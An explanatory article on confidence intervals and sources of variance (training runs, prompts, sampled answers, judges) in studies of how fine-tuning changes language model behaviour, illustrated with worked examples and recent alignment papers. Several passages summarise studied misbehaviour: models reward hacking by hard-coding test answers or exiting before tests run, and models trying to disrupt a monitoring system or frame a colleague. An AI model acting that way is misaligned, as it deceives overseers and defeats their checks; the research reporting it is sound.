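# Confidence intervals for the effects of training on language model behaviour

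## What does a confidence interval around a training effect promise?

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, produced by a method with a stated success rate. If the method gives 95% intervals, about 95 of every 100 studies that use it should produce a range that contains the true value. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to behave as intended, report such intervals when they estimate how much a change in training alters a language model's behaviour. Repeating the whole study would give a slightly different estimate, because training involves random choices, the test questions are a small sample of the possible ones, and a model often gives different answers to the same question. Whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time depends on which of these sources of variation the researchers allowed for.

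### The parts of a training study

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned something narrow and bad, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available language model, by training each one further on a different small dataset. One dataset held 6,000 coding requests answered with code with security holes, and the other held requests answered with safe code.

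A *training intervention* is a deliberate change to a model's training data, objective or procedure whose effect on behaviour a study measures. Here, the intervention is swapping one dataset for the other. A *recipe* is everything that fixes a training procedure except its random draws, including the starting model, the dataset, the learning rate and, in this study, the 750 training steps of eight examples each. Because their datasets differ, the study compares two recipes. A *run* is one execution of a recipe and yields one trained model. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random draws, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at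 one point during a run. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints, from step 11 to the end, of a separate run that updated all of the model's weights.

A *prompt* is the question or instruction that a model receives. Drake and Eberstadt gave every trained model the same eight open-ended prompts, none of them about code, and sampled 100 answers per prompt from each model. A study that tests every run on the same prompts has a *crossed design*. A second language model, the automated judge, scored all 800 answers from each model. An answer counted as bad if it scored at least 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Because the judge can make mistakes, one of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing its scores and agreed with it on 176. That sample was weighted towards answers the judge had flagged.

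For seeds 1 to 4, the published rates correspond to these counts:

| Seed | Bad answers of 800, insecure code | Bad answers of 800, secure code | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 44 | 0 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 23 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The *effect* of an intervention is the difference in average behaviour between the two recipes. Drake and Eberstadt estimate it at 3.31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 6.28. The fourth run used the same recipe as the other three, but the resulting model was no worse than its control.

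### What the 95% refers to

The true effect is a fixed, unknown number, and any one interval either contains it or does not. The 95% is the method's intended *coverage*, which is the share of intervals that would contain the true effect if someone repeated the study thousands of times and computed a new interval each time. A 95% interval whose actual coverage is below 95% *undercovers*, and a reader who trusts the label will mistake chance for a finding more often than expected.

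We can't measure an interval's coverage from one real study, because we don't know the true value. Statisticians instead simulate studies using a true value they choose. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 language model test results, with between 3 and 100 questions each, from known true scores, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation (SD) that the estimate would show across repeated studies. The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title), by which averages of many independent numbers follow a bell curve. The textbook interval's coverage was roughly right with many questions but poor with few. An alternative called the Wilson interval had good coverage in the small samples too.

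The meaning of "repeating the study" is obvious in a simulation, because the programmer specified what gets redrawn, but it isn't obvious in a training study. One could sample new answers from the same models, write new prompts, train new models, or do all of these, and the coverage of a given interval will depend on which of them are redrawn.

### The bootstrap on four numbers

The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty in a result by recomputing it on many artificial datasets resampled from the real one. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that a researcher would ideally draw many fresh samples from the population and see how much the result varies. Since that is impossible or too expensive, the researcher draws samples from the existing data instead, treating them as a stand-in for the population.

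The four differences in the table, 5.00, 5.50, 2.75 and 0.00, are enough to show the procedure. Their average is 3.31.

1. Draw four numbers from the four, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will come up twice and others not at all. One such draw is 5.50, 0.00, 5.50, 2.75.
2. Average them. This draw gives 3.44.
3. Repeat many times. Another draw, 0.00, 0.00, 2.75, 5.00, gives 1.94. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 repetitions or more when accuracy matters, but four numbers allow only 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely draws, so here one can simply list them all.
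4. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which is about six at each end.

The middle 95% of the recomputed results runs from 1.25 to 5.25. This range is called the *percentile interval* because its ends are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. It lies well above zero, which should look suspicious given that one run in four showed no effect.

The bootstrap does understate the uncertainty when there are only four runs. It measures how much the four results vary around their own average, which is usually less than they vary around the true one. Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap standard error for an average of n numbers is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The shortfall is negligible with 50 numbers but 13% with four. Here the bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.09 points, while the usual formula gives 1.26. This is partly why percentile intervals from small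 samples contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies. Drawing more resamples would not help, since they would all come from the same four runs.

The *resampling unit* is what the analyst draws with replacement. It can be an answer, a prompt, a *cluster* of prompts (a group whose measurements tend to err together) or a whole run. In the four-number example it was a pair of runs with the same seed. Drake and Eberstadt got their interval of 0.84 to 6.28 from a bootstrap grouped by question. The estimate is identical but the interval is a good deal wider, probably because there were only eight questions and some drew more bad answers than others. Hesterberg's rule for choosing the unit is to resample the same way the sample was produced. A training study samples both runs and prompts, so an analyst following this rule would probably resample the two together,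 which takes some care.

### Three different true values

Whether a confidence interval is correct depends on which quantity it is meant to contain, and a phrase such as "the effect of training on insecure code" could refer to at least three different quantities.

**The difference between two particular trained models.** A company choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to compare those two, so variation across training seeds doesn't matter. The uncertainty comes from the prompts and the sampled answers. A *prompt-level interval* measures it by resampling prompts or answers while holding the trained models fixed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the basic theory, treating the questions in a test as random draws from a larger unseen population. The standard error is the SD of the two models' question-by-question score differences, divided by the square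 root of the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean difference. Working with differences usually narrows the interval, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and this shared difficulty cancels. Miller's formulas have no term for variation between training runs, which is appropriate as long as the claim is about two finished models.

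Studies of training use the same sort of interval, and readers can easily assume it covers more uncertainty than it does. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on worked mathematics problems, with three seeds each, to test whether it helps more to share a topic with the test problems or to share a method of solution. Sharing a method did better by 10.8 percentage points on average. To compute the intervals, they averaged each problem's results over the three seeds and then resampled problems. They state that these intervals are conditional on the trained checkpoints and "do not incorporate training-seed variability", and they list the result for each seed separately. All 15 combinations of model and seed favoured shared method, so variation between seeds seems unlikely to overturn the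 conclusion in this case, though the intervals alone could not have shown that.

A confidence interval for **the difference between two recipes on these prompts** is about what each recipe tends to produce, and the training runs are a sample of that. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The MultiBERTs* that experiments on a single checkpoint support conclusions about that checkpoint, but not necessarily about the procedure that made it. To let others study the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and released all 25 models. Dietterich (1998) had raised the same concern earlier in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which checked five tests of whether one learning algorithm beats another by counting how often each detected a difference where none existed.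 Two widely used tests did so often enough in some situations that he advised never using them.

A *run-level interval* suits this target. It treats each training run as one observation, averaging all of the run's answers into a single score, and is calculated from the spread of those scores. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that when all runs share one test set, the spread between runs correctly estimates all the variance that matters for the difference *on that test set*. This includes the noise from sampling answers, which doesn't need to be modelled separately.

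Sometimes people care only about these exact prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published in advance. Wang argues that for most tests, people want to know about an underlying ability. The choice of questions is then a source of error that repeated runs on the same questions cannot reveal.

Most claims in alignment research are about **the difference between two recipes on new prompts of the same kind**. Training on insecure code, for example, is a concern because of how the model might answer questions in general, not just the eight used to test it. An interval for this difference has to account for variation in both runs and prompts. Knopov and Shvai explain why an interval based on runs alone is not enough. One recipe may happen to do well on the prompts in the test, and because every run uses the same prompts,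 more runs will not average this luck out and the spread between runs will not reveal it. Resampling the prompts does account for it, provided that they are roughly a random sample of their kind. If the set is unrepresentative of what people will ask, resampling cannot help, and only a different set of prompts would show the problem.

Some researchers report two partial intervals. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives one set of intervals computed by resampling the 1,000 test items with the trained models held fixed, and another computed by comparing scores across three seeds with the test items held fixed. Its authors don't interpret differences that neither kind of interval distinguishes from zero. Together the two intervals are much more informative than either alone, but they still don't cover the difference between recipes on new prompts, as a numerical example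 will show.

### Adding up the variance

Suppose a study executes each of two recipes R times, tests every trained model on the same P prompts, and samples K answers to each prompt. Miller and Wang both split the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. Knopov and Shvai supply the part from training runs. Put together, the variance of the estimated difference between the recipes is

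$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{R\,P\,K}$$

where σ_run is the SD of a recipe's true average from one run to the next, σ_prompt is the SD across prompts of the true difference between the recipes, and σ_answer is the SD of single answers to one prompt. The run and answer terms carry a 2 because each recipe has its own runs and its own answers. The prompt term does not, because σ_prompt already describes a difference. The standard error is the square root of the total.

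The following numbers are invented. Each recipe has 4 runs, there are 50 prompts, and each model gives 20 answers per prompt. The run SD is 0.05, so a recipe's rate of bad answers typically moves by about five percentage points between seeds. The SD of the per-prompt difference is 0.20. The SD of single answers is 0.4, which is what one gets if an answer is bad 20% of the time. The three terms are then

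- runs: 2 × 0.05² / 4 = 0.00125
- prompts: 0.20² / 50 = 0.00080
- answers: 2 × 0.4² / (4 × 50 × 20) = 0.00008

They add up to 0.00213, which gives a standard error of about 0.046. An analyst who ignores the runs adds only the last two and gets a standard error of about 0.030.

Say the study finds that the intervention raised the rate of bad answers by 0.08, or eight percentage points. The 95% interval depends on the target:

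| Target | Terms that count | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These eight trained models, these prompts | answers | 0.009 | 0.062 to 0.098 |
| These eight trained models, new prompts | prompts, answers | 0.030 | 0.022 to 0.138 |
| The two recipes, these prompts | runs, answers | 0.036 | 0.009 to 0.151 |
| The two recipes, new prompts | runs, prompts, answers | 0.046 | −0.010 to 0.170 |

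Each of these is a correct 95% interval for the target in its own row. It is a mistake to compute the interval in one row and use it for the target in another. The prompt-level interval extends 0.058 either side of the estimate, which is only 1.26 times the standard error for recipes on new prompts. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.26 standard errors of the truth about 79% of the time, so a prompt-level interval used for this target would miss in about one study out of five, instead of the one in twenty expected of a 95% interval. In this study the choice of interval also changes the conclusion, since the prompt-level interval excludes zero and the full interval does not.

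The run-level interval also excludes zero. A careful researcher could therefore report two partial intervals that both exclude zero and still have no 95% interval that supports the claim about recipes on new prompts. Each partial interval leaves out a term of the sum, and in this example omitting either term is enough to make the interval exclude zero.

Collecting more test data makes the mismatch worse. Going from 50 prompts to 500 cuts the prompt-level standard error from 0.030 to 0.009, which narrows the interval. But the run term stays the same, so the full standard error only falls to 0.037, and the prompt-level interval's coverage of the difference between recipes drops from 79% to about 38%. Knopov and Shvai describe the variance between runs as a floor that a larger test set cannot lower. Extra answers per prompt help even less in this example because the answer term is already small.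 With unlimited answers to the original 50 prompts, the full standard error would still be 0.045.

The example makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats the three SDs as known, but a real study has to estimate the run SD from four runs per recipe, which makes a properly computed interval wider still. It also assumes that the prompts are independent of one another and that the two recipes' runs are independent, although runs that share a seed or a starting model may give similar results. Sellam and colleagues recommend estimating that correlation when the runs come in natural pairs, and a positive correlation shrinks the run term.

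The formula also leaves out some interactions, which are cases where the influence of one factor depends on another. It includes the interaction between recipe and prompt, since σ_prompt measures how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt, but omits the one between run and prompt. A trained model may have quirks on certain prompts that other models from the same recipe lack. If those quirks had an SD of 0.10, they would add 2 × 0.10² / (4 × 50) = 0.0001 to the variance and raise the standard error from 0.046 to 0.047. That is a small change, but quirks would matter much more in a study with one run and eight prompts. The formula has no term for the judge either. If the judge is erratic on some prompts, it adds noise that more prompts will average out. If it consistently gives lower scores to the style of answer that one recipe produces, it shifts the estimate by the same amount in every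 run, however many runs and prompts the study has.

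## How do alignment studies report uncertainty now?

No one seems to have published a count of how many alignment papers report confidence intervals, or which kinds they report. Two recent surveys cover related work. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used statistical tests. Safety is a small part of that literature. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data Bean and colleagues released has nine benchmarks in its safety category.

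The other survey covers model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) started with the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026 and read the cards of the top 100 and of 200 others drawn at random. In the random group, 198 models had a card. Of these, 144 gave evaluation scores and 110 listed a fixed seed, usually 42, the software's default. Only three of the 198 cards reported results from more than one training run, and none of the 98 cards in the top group did. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of cards outside the top 100 that report more than one run is roughly 0.5% to 4.4%.

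According to two of the cards, the released model was the best of three seeds. If run scores follow a bell curve, the best of three scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean, so anyone who repeats the recipe should expect a lower score than the one on the card. Choi and colleagues also ran 2,124 fine-tuning runs of their own, mainly to study recipes that occasionally fail outright.

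Neither survey covers alignment papers. The closest evidence is a pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which coded ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers ahead of a study of at least 30. Nine of the ten substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The markers don't cover whether a paper reports intervals or how many runs it used, but in a separate audit of eight alignment papers, Navaie found almost no structured or quantified accounts of uncertainty. Both samples are tiny, and one person did all the coding in the pilot. Still, the results suggest that alignment researchers are more willing to write about uncertainty than to quantify it.

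Without a proper survey, this section relies on individual studies. The studies below, all from 2026, illustrate the different resampling units in use. They aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common each practice is.

### Three seeds and no interval

Some researchers repeat the training a few times and report the average. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on good advice and tested whether the models would apply it where it does harm. For example, a model that learns that researchers should usually keep their raw data may also recommend that an app keep its users' private recordings. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and the published figures are means over three runs with different seeds. On privacy questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning, depending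 on the model, to 11.9–31.2% afterwards.

That result probably doesn't need an interval, because the rate rose by more than ten percentage points in all four models. The smaller changes are harder to judge. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on descriptions of dangerous activities raised its rate of misaligned answers about physical safety from 20.9% to 27.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on the privacy or gender data lowered that rate to 10.4% and 11.7% respectively, a larger change than the one above, even though those data are unrelated to physical safety. If we compare against those two models instead of the original one, the effect of the dangerous-activity data grows from 6 points to about 16. Readers can't tell from the means alone how much of these changes would recur with new seeds.

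*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the mean plus or minus one standard deviation over three seeds in its main figures. The seeds vary the order of the training data and the subset of examples. The checklist completed for the paper permits one-standard-deviation error bars if authors label them as such.

A reader could still mistake these one-SD ranges for 95% confidence intervals. If run scores follow a bell curve, a range of one SD either side of a three-run mean contains the recipe's true average about 77% of the time, and a 95% interval would have to be about two and a half times as wide. The 77% falls to 71% if the software divides by three rather than two when computing the variance, as the Python library NumPy does by default.

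### Intervals over prompts or answers

Researchers who study emergent misalignment have good reason to worry about their choice of prompts. Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered it, asked models a small set of open-ended questions and had a language model judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies have kept this evaluation. Gupta and colleagues found that many of these studies ask around 50 questions and some ask fewer than ten. They want researchers to justify the number of questions and runs by the size of the claimed effect.

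Domingues and colleagues dealt with the first of these. They assembled 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models once on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 trained models. Their intervals come from 300 bootstrap resamples of the test items. On their scale, zero means fine-tuning left a model as aligned as before, and one is the worst possible score.

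With so many items, the intervals are very narrow. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217, with an interval from 0.210 to 0.223. Qwen3-32B scored 0.197, and the authors treat the two models as clearly separated because their intervals don't overlap. They also say that the intervals leave out variation between training runs, because there was only one seed per combination.

Suppose that repeating a fine-tuning run with a new seed typically moved its score by 0.05, a moderate figure invented for illustration. Each model's overall score averages 13 runs, so variation between runs would give it a standard error of 0.05/√13, or 0.014. The difference between two models would have a standard error of 0.020 from this source alone. That is as large as the gap between Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B, so their order could easily reverse if someone repeated the training. The gap between the two most susceptible models, which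 scored 0.565 and 0.306, would be far too large for this variation to reverse.

Most of the 13 datasets have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts but good answers. Domingues and colleagues used the same seed to train on both versions, and they argue that a difference between the two resulting models therefore can't come from training randomness. This seems too strong, because the models learn from different answers and a given seed need not affect both in the same way. Drake and Eberstadt's pairs of runs also shared seeds, and their differences still ranged from 0 to 5.5 percentage points.

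*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what its intervals omit. It resamples prompts or items for most behavioural measures, uses the textbook formula for capability tests, and uses Wilson intervals for two results where the scores of individual items were unavailable. It states that none of these intervals captures judge errors or variation across training seeds. For a measure based on the worst of several answers, the intervals also ignore that a new set of answers would have a different worst one.

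The same authors noticed that some of their intervals changed with the bootstrap's random numbers when they drew only 2,000 resamples, so they switched to 10,000 for those results, as Hesterberg advises.

### Clusters of related scenarios

Test prompts often come in groups. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models will carry out harmful requests through software tools, such as filtering out job candidates who live in poor neighbourhoods. Its test set has 40 scenarios, each in five languages, and the model answers each version four times, giving 800 responses per condition. A model that refuses a request in English will often refuse it in Portuguese too, so these 800 responses contain much less information than 800 unrelated ones.

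The authors therefore resampled whole families of related scenarios, keeping all translations and repeated answers together. In the extreme case where all 20 responses to each scenario agree, the study effectively has 40 observations, and resampling single responses would give an interval about 4.5 times too narrow. Drake and Eberstadt bootstrap by question for the same reason.

In *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations during use, rather than by training. This left the weights unchanged, so there were no training runs to vary. But they estimated the vector from 35 other scenarios, and a different 35 would have produced a somewhat different vector. Their intervals treat the estimated vector and the judge's labels as fixed, much as a prompt-level interval treats the trained models as fixed. Clustering helps an interval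 reflect uncertainty from the prompts, but not from whatever the researchers built beforehand.

### Intervals over runs

A few studies do treat the run as the unit. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) examines subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that never mentions them. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love pandas, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers names the panda as its favourite animal more often than before.

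Each condition had five students, trained with different seeds. Each student answered 50 versions of the question 100 times, and its 5,000 answers were combined into a single rate. The 95% interval is a *t-interval*. With five runs, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean of the five rates, instead of the usual 1.96, to allow for estimating the spread from so few runs.

This is a run-level interval, but it covers only the variation that comes from what the seed changes. Here the seed set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The examples themselves stayed the same, because the teacher generated 30,000 sequences once for each trait, and all five students trained on the same 10,000 kept after filtering. If the strength of the effect depends on which sequences the teacher happened to generate, comparing the five runs can't reveal it. The interval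 therefore applies to training on this particular dataset, which is narrower than the claim that a preference for pandas, or preferences in general, transfer through numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues treat each animal, actor or politician as one replication of the experiment and ask whether the effect appears broadly. Each trait has its own teacher dataset, so agreement across traits is also evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky batch of numbers. The agreement was incomplete, because for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on the elephant, dog and tiger data became less likely to name those animals. A narrow interval around one of these negative results would show only that students of the same dataset behave alike. A new batch of sequences from the same teacher might have given a different result.

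Repeating runs took little computing time in this case, about 28 minutes for each combination of model, task, trait and seed. The whole project ran about 1,094 combinations, each with its own data generation, training and testing, in around 518 hours on consumer graphics cards. Domingues and colleagues say they used one seed because of the cost of computing. That reason is more understandable for their 104 combinations, which include a model with 70 billion parameters.

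### One comparison analysed both ways

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, analysed the same experiment first by evaluation sample and then by run. They started from an Anthropic study of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models that learned to do this on coding problems also became misaligned in other ways. The study reduced this wider misalignment with *inoculation prompting*, which means describing reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompt. The models still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly failed to appear.

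Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, without controlling the later training. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with ordinary text. They then trained it on 103 coding problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The problems' tests had deliberate errors, and a model could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they gave the original model the same reinforcement learning, with and without an inoculation prompt. They did four reinforcement learning runs per condition for the document-trained model and five per condition for the original.

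They scored each resulting model on ten measures of misalignment and averaged the scores. Eight are ratings of the model's behaviour across 101 scenarios, in which one language model plays the user and another judges the transcript. The other two are the rates at which the model tried to disrupt a planned monitoring system and to frame a colleague for a violation, each measured over 100 trials.

The documents appeared to work at first. The model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and to its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a reward-hacking model that had not been given the documents.

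The error bars in the main figure come from pooling the scores from all runs in a condition and resampling them individually. Four runs of 101 scenarios give 404 scores, and each resample draws 404 times with replacement, taking about 101 scores, give or take nine, from each run. The runs therefore keep nearly equal weight in every resample, and the differences between them barely change the average from one resample to the next. Resampling whole runs instead would leave any given run out of 32% of the resamples.

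Another problem with pooling is that it treats the four models' scores on the same scenario as unrelated. If all four models always got the same score on a given scenario, the pooled interval around that condition's average would be half as wide as an interval for new scenarios should be. Goudarzi and colleagues avoided this by averaging over seeds before they resampled problems. The two procedures use the same data and are easy to confuse in a figure caption.

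Jose and Stastny acknowledge in an appendix that their main error bars can understate the variance between runs, and they repeat the analysis treating each run as one observation. The four document-trained runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five reward-hacking runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the two groups don't overlap. The document-trained scores still vary considerably, and the standard error of their average is at least 0.037 whatever the two middle scores were.

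They then ran an exact *permutation test*, which calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the labels on the runs were arbitrary. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine runs to call document-trained. The real labelling puts the four highest scores in one group, and no other labelling gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. This is the lowest p-value possible when comparing four runs with five. The comparison with inoculation-prompted runs also gave 0.008.

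However, training on the documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before any reinforcement learning, mostly on the monitoring test. When that test was excluded, the two p-values were 0.016 and 0.024.

So the conclusion still holds after the change of unit. The document-trained reward hackers also scored worse on all ten measures, which makes it less likely that a few odd scenarios produced the result. A reader who saw only the main figure would have reached the right conclusion, but only because the difference happened to be large compared with the variation between runs, and the pooled error bars couldn't have shown that.

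The run-level analysis has a limitation similar to the one in the subliminal learning study. All four document-trained runs seem to start from the same model, so they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the document training that came before it. Repeating the document training, with the same documents or a newly generated set, might have produced a better or worse starting point. The permutation test is therefore good evidence that this particular document-trained model responds badly to reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about the method in general. Jose and Stastny say that a larger or better designed set of documents might work.

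### The target each interval serves

The table matches each study's interval to the targets from the earlier numerical example.

| Study | Training runs per condition | Unit resampled | Target the interval serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakman and colleagues | 3 | none, mean only | no interval |
| *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* | 3 | none, mean ± 1 SD | no 95% interval |
| Domingues and colleagues | 1 | test item | these trained models, new prompts |
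| Goudarzi and colleagues | 3 | problem, after averaging over seeds | these trained models, new prompts |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 4 | question with all its answers | these trained models, new prompts |
| Bonás and colleagues | no training | family of scenarios | these steering vectors, new prompts |
| Jose and Stastny, main figure | 4 or 5 | single score, pooled over runs | none exactly |
| Jose and Stastny, appendix | 4 or 5 | run | the recipes, these prompts, with the document training held fixed |
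| van der Weijden and colleagues | 5 | run, by t-interval | the recipes, these prompts, with the teacher's data held fixed |

None of these intervals is for the difference between two recipes on new prompts, although most of the headline claims are about such differences, for example that one model family is more prone to emergent misalignment than another, or that synthetic documents fail to inoculate. Several papers state clearly which source of variation they left out, but readers have to guess how much variation it would add to judge whether the claim still holds.

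## How much do results change with the run, the prompts and the judge?

When an interval leaves out the variation between runs, a reader needs some idea of how large that variation usually is. Few research groups have measured it, and their results differ widely. Training again with a new seed moves a score by less than half a percentage point in some studies and by eight or nine points in others. The variation from prompts and judges also depends heavily on the test.

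### Differences between runs

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how repeatable this result is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They ran each combination with five different seeds and took five checkpoints from each run. Further runs on answers that the Llama model had written itself brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test and used an automated judge to count the share that the checkpoint fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

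Some of that gap probably comes from sampling answers, since this comparison appears to use a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random a model's answers are). With one answer to each of 440 requests, sampling gives a score an SD of at most 0.02. Five such scores would typically span no more than about 0.05, so training probably contributed to the gap too. But this was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and checkpoint, so it overstates how much a new seed usually changes the score.

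A much larger model varied by a similar amount on a different task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B to reason in Greek. They trained it three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed, which set the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The models always produced their most likely next word, so none of this 7.7-point range came from random sampling of answers.

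None of the effects they had measured was that large, and the repeat runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One effect, a 6.9-point change in accuracy, still held because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about relying on a single training run. The researchers study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, and measure reward-seeking as the difference between the two copies' behaviour. Each rate they report comes from a single run, so they checked the variation between runs by training one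 copy of gpt-oss-20b five times. The share of its programs in one of the two styles ranged from 82% to 88% partway through training, and from 82% to 86% at the end. The gaps they report elsewhere are typically 30 to 60 points, so they treat a single run as a reasonable estimate.

### Why the measurements disagree

These ranges are similar in absolute terms, at nine points, eight points, and four to six points. The conclusions differ mainly because the effects differ in size. A run SD of three points hardly matters when the gap is 40 points, but it is as large as many of the differences that Kirouane and Petrocheilos were trying to interpret. Fraser and colleagues found both a large and a small effect in one study. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination they tried. Raising the temperature also made the Llama models more harmful on average, but by so little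 that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded otherwise.

The studies also differ in what they changed between repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues kept the training data fixed, as did Kirouane and Petrocheilos. Højmark and colleagues drew a new sample of documents for each run, but from a pool only about 20% larger than the sample. Any two runs therefore shared 81–84% of their documents, so they describe the resulting spread as a lower bound. They also used an earlier version of their recipe, although they deliberately picked a setting whose results had varied a lot in exploratory work.

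The experiment was too small to separate variation between training runs from sampling noise. Each run had only 200 to 245 usable answers, so a rate near 85% has a sampling SD of up to 2.5 points. The rates of five identical models would typically span up to 5.9 points, which is about the observed range. The results therefore show that variation between runs is small compared with a 30-point gap, but they can't distinguish a run SD of two points from one of zero.

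On some tasks, small differences between models can produce large differences in score. The Greek test combines mathematics, common sense and logic, and the logic score fell from 56.2 with the first seed to 35.6 with the second. If the overall score weights the three subjects equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost. Logic answers could be true, false or unknown, and in one comparison Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a new seed had mostly shifted the model's answers from "true" to "unknown". The model from the second seed also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The three models were much more alike in how they reasoned, since all of them reasoned in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words.

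The training data also matters. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on four versions of the answers to the same 519 prompts, with three seeds per version. Han then tested how often each model answered 8,139 ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct response is that the answer is unknown. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

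| Answers in the training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long originals | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| Originals cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
| Short, rewritten in a new style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short, keeping hedges and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

A closely related score differed by only 0.013 points between two tests of the same checkpoint, so almost all of this spread comes from training. All 12 runs used the same learning rate, prompts and number of examples, so a run SD measured on one dataset may be a poor estimate of the run SD on another, even when the other settings are the same.

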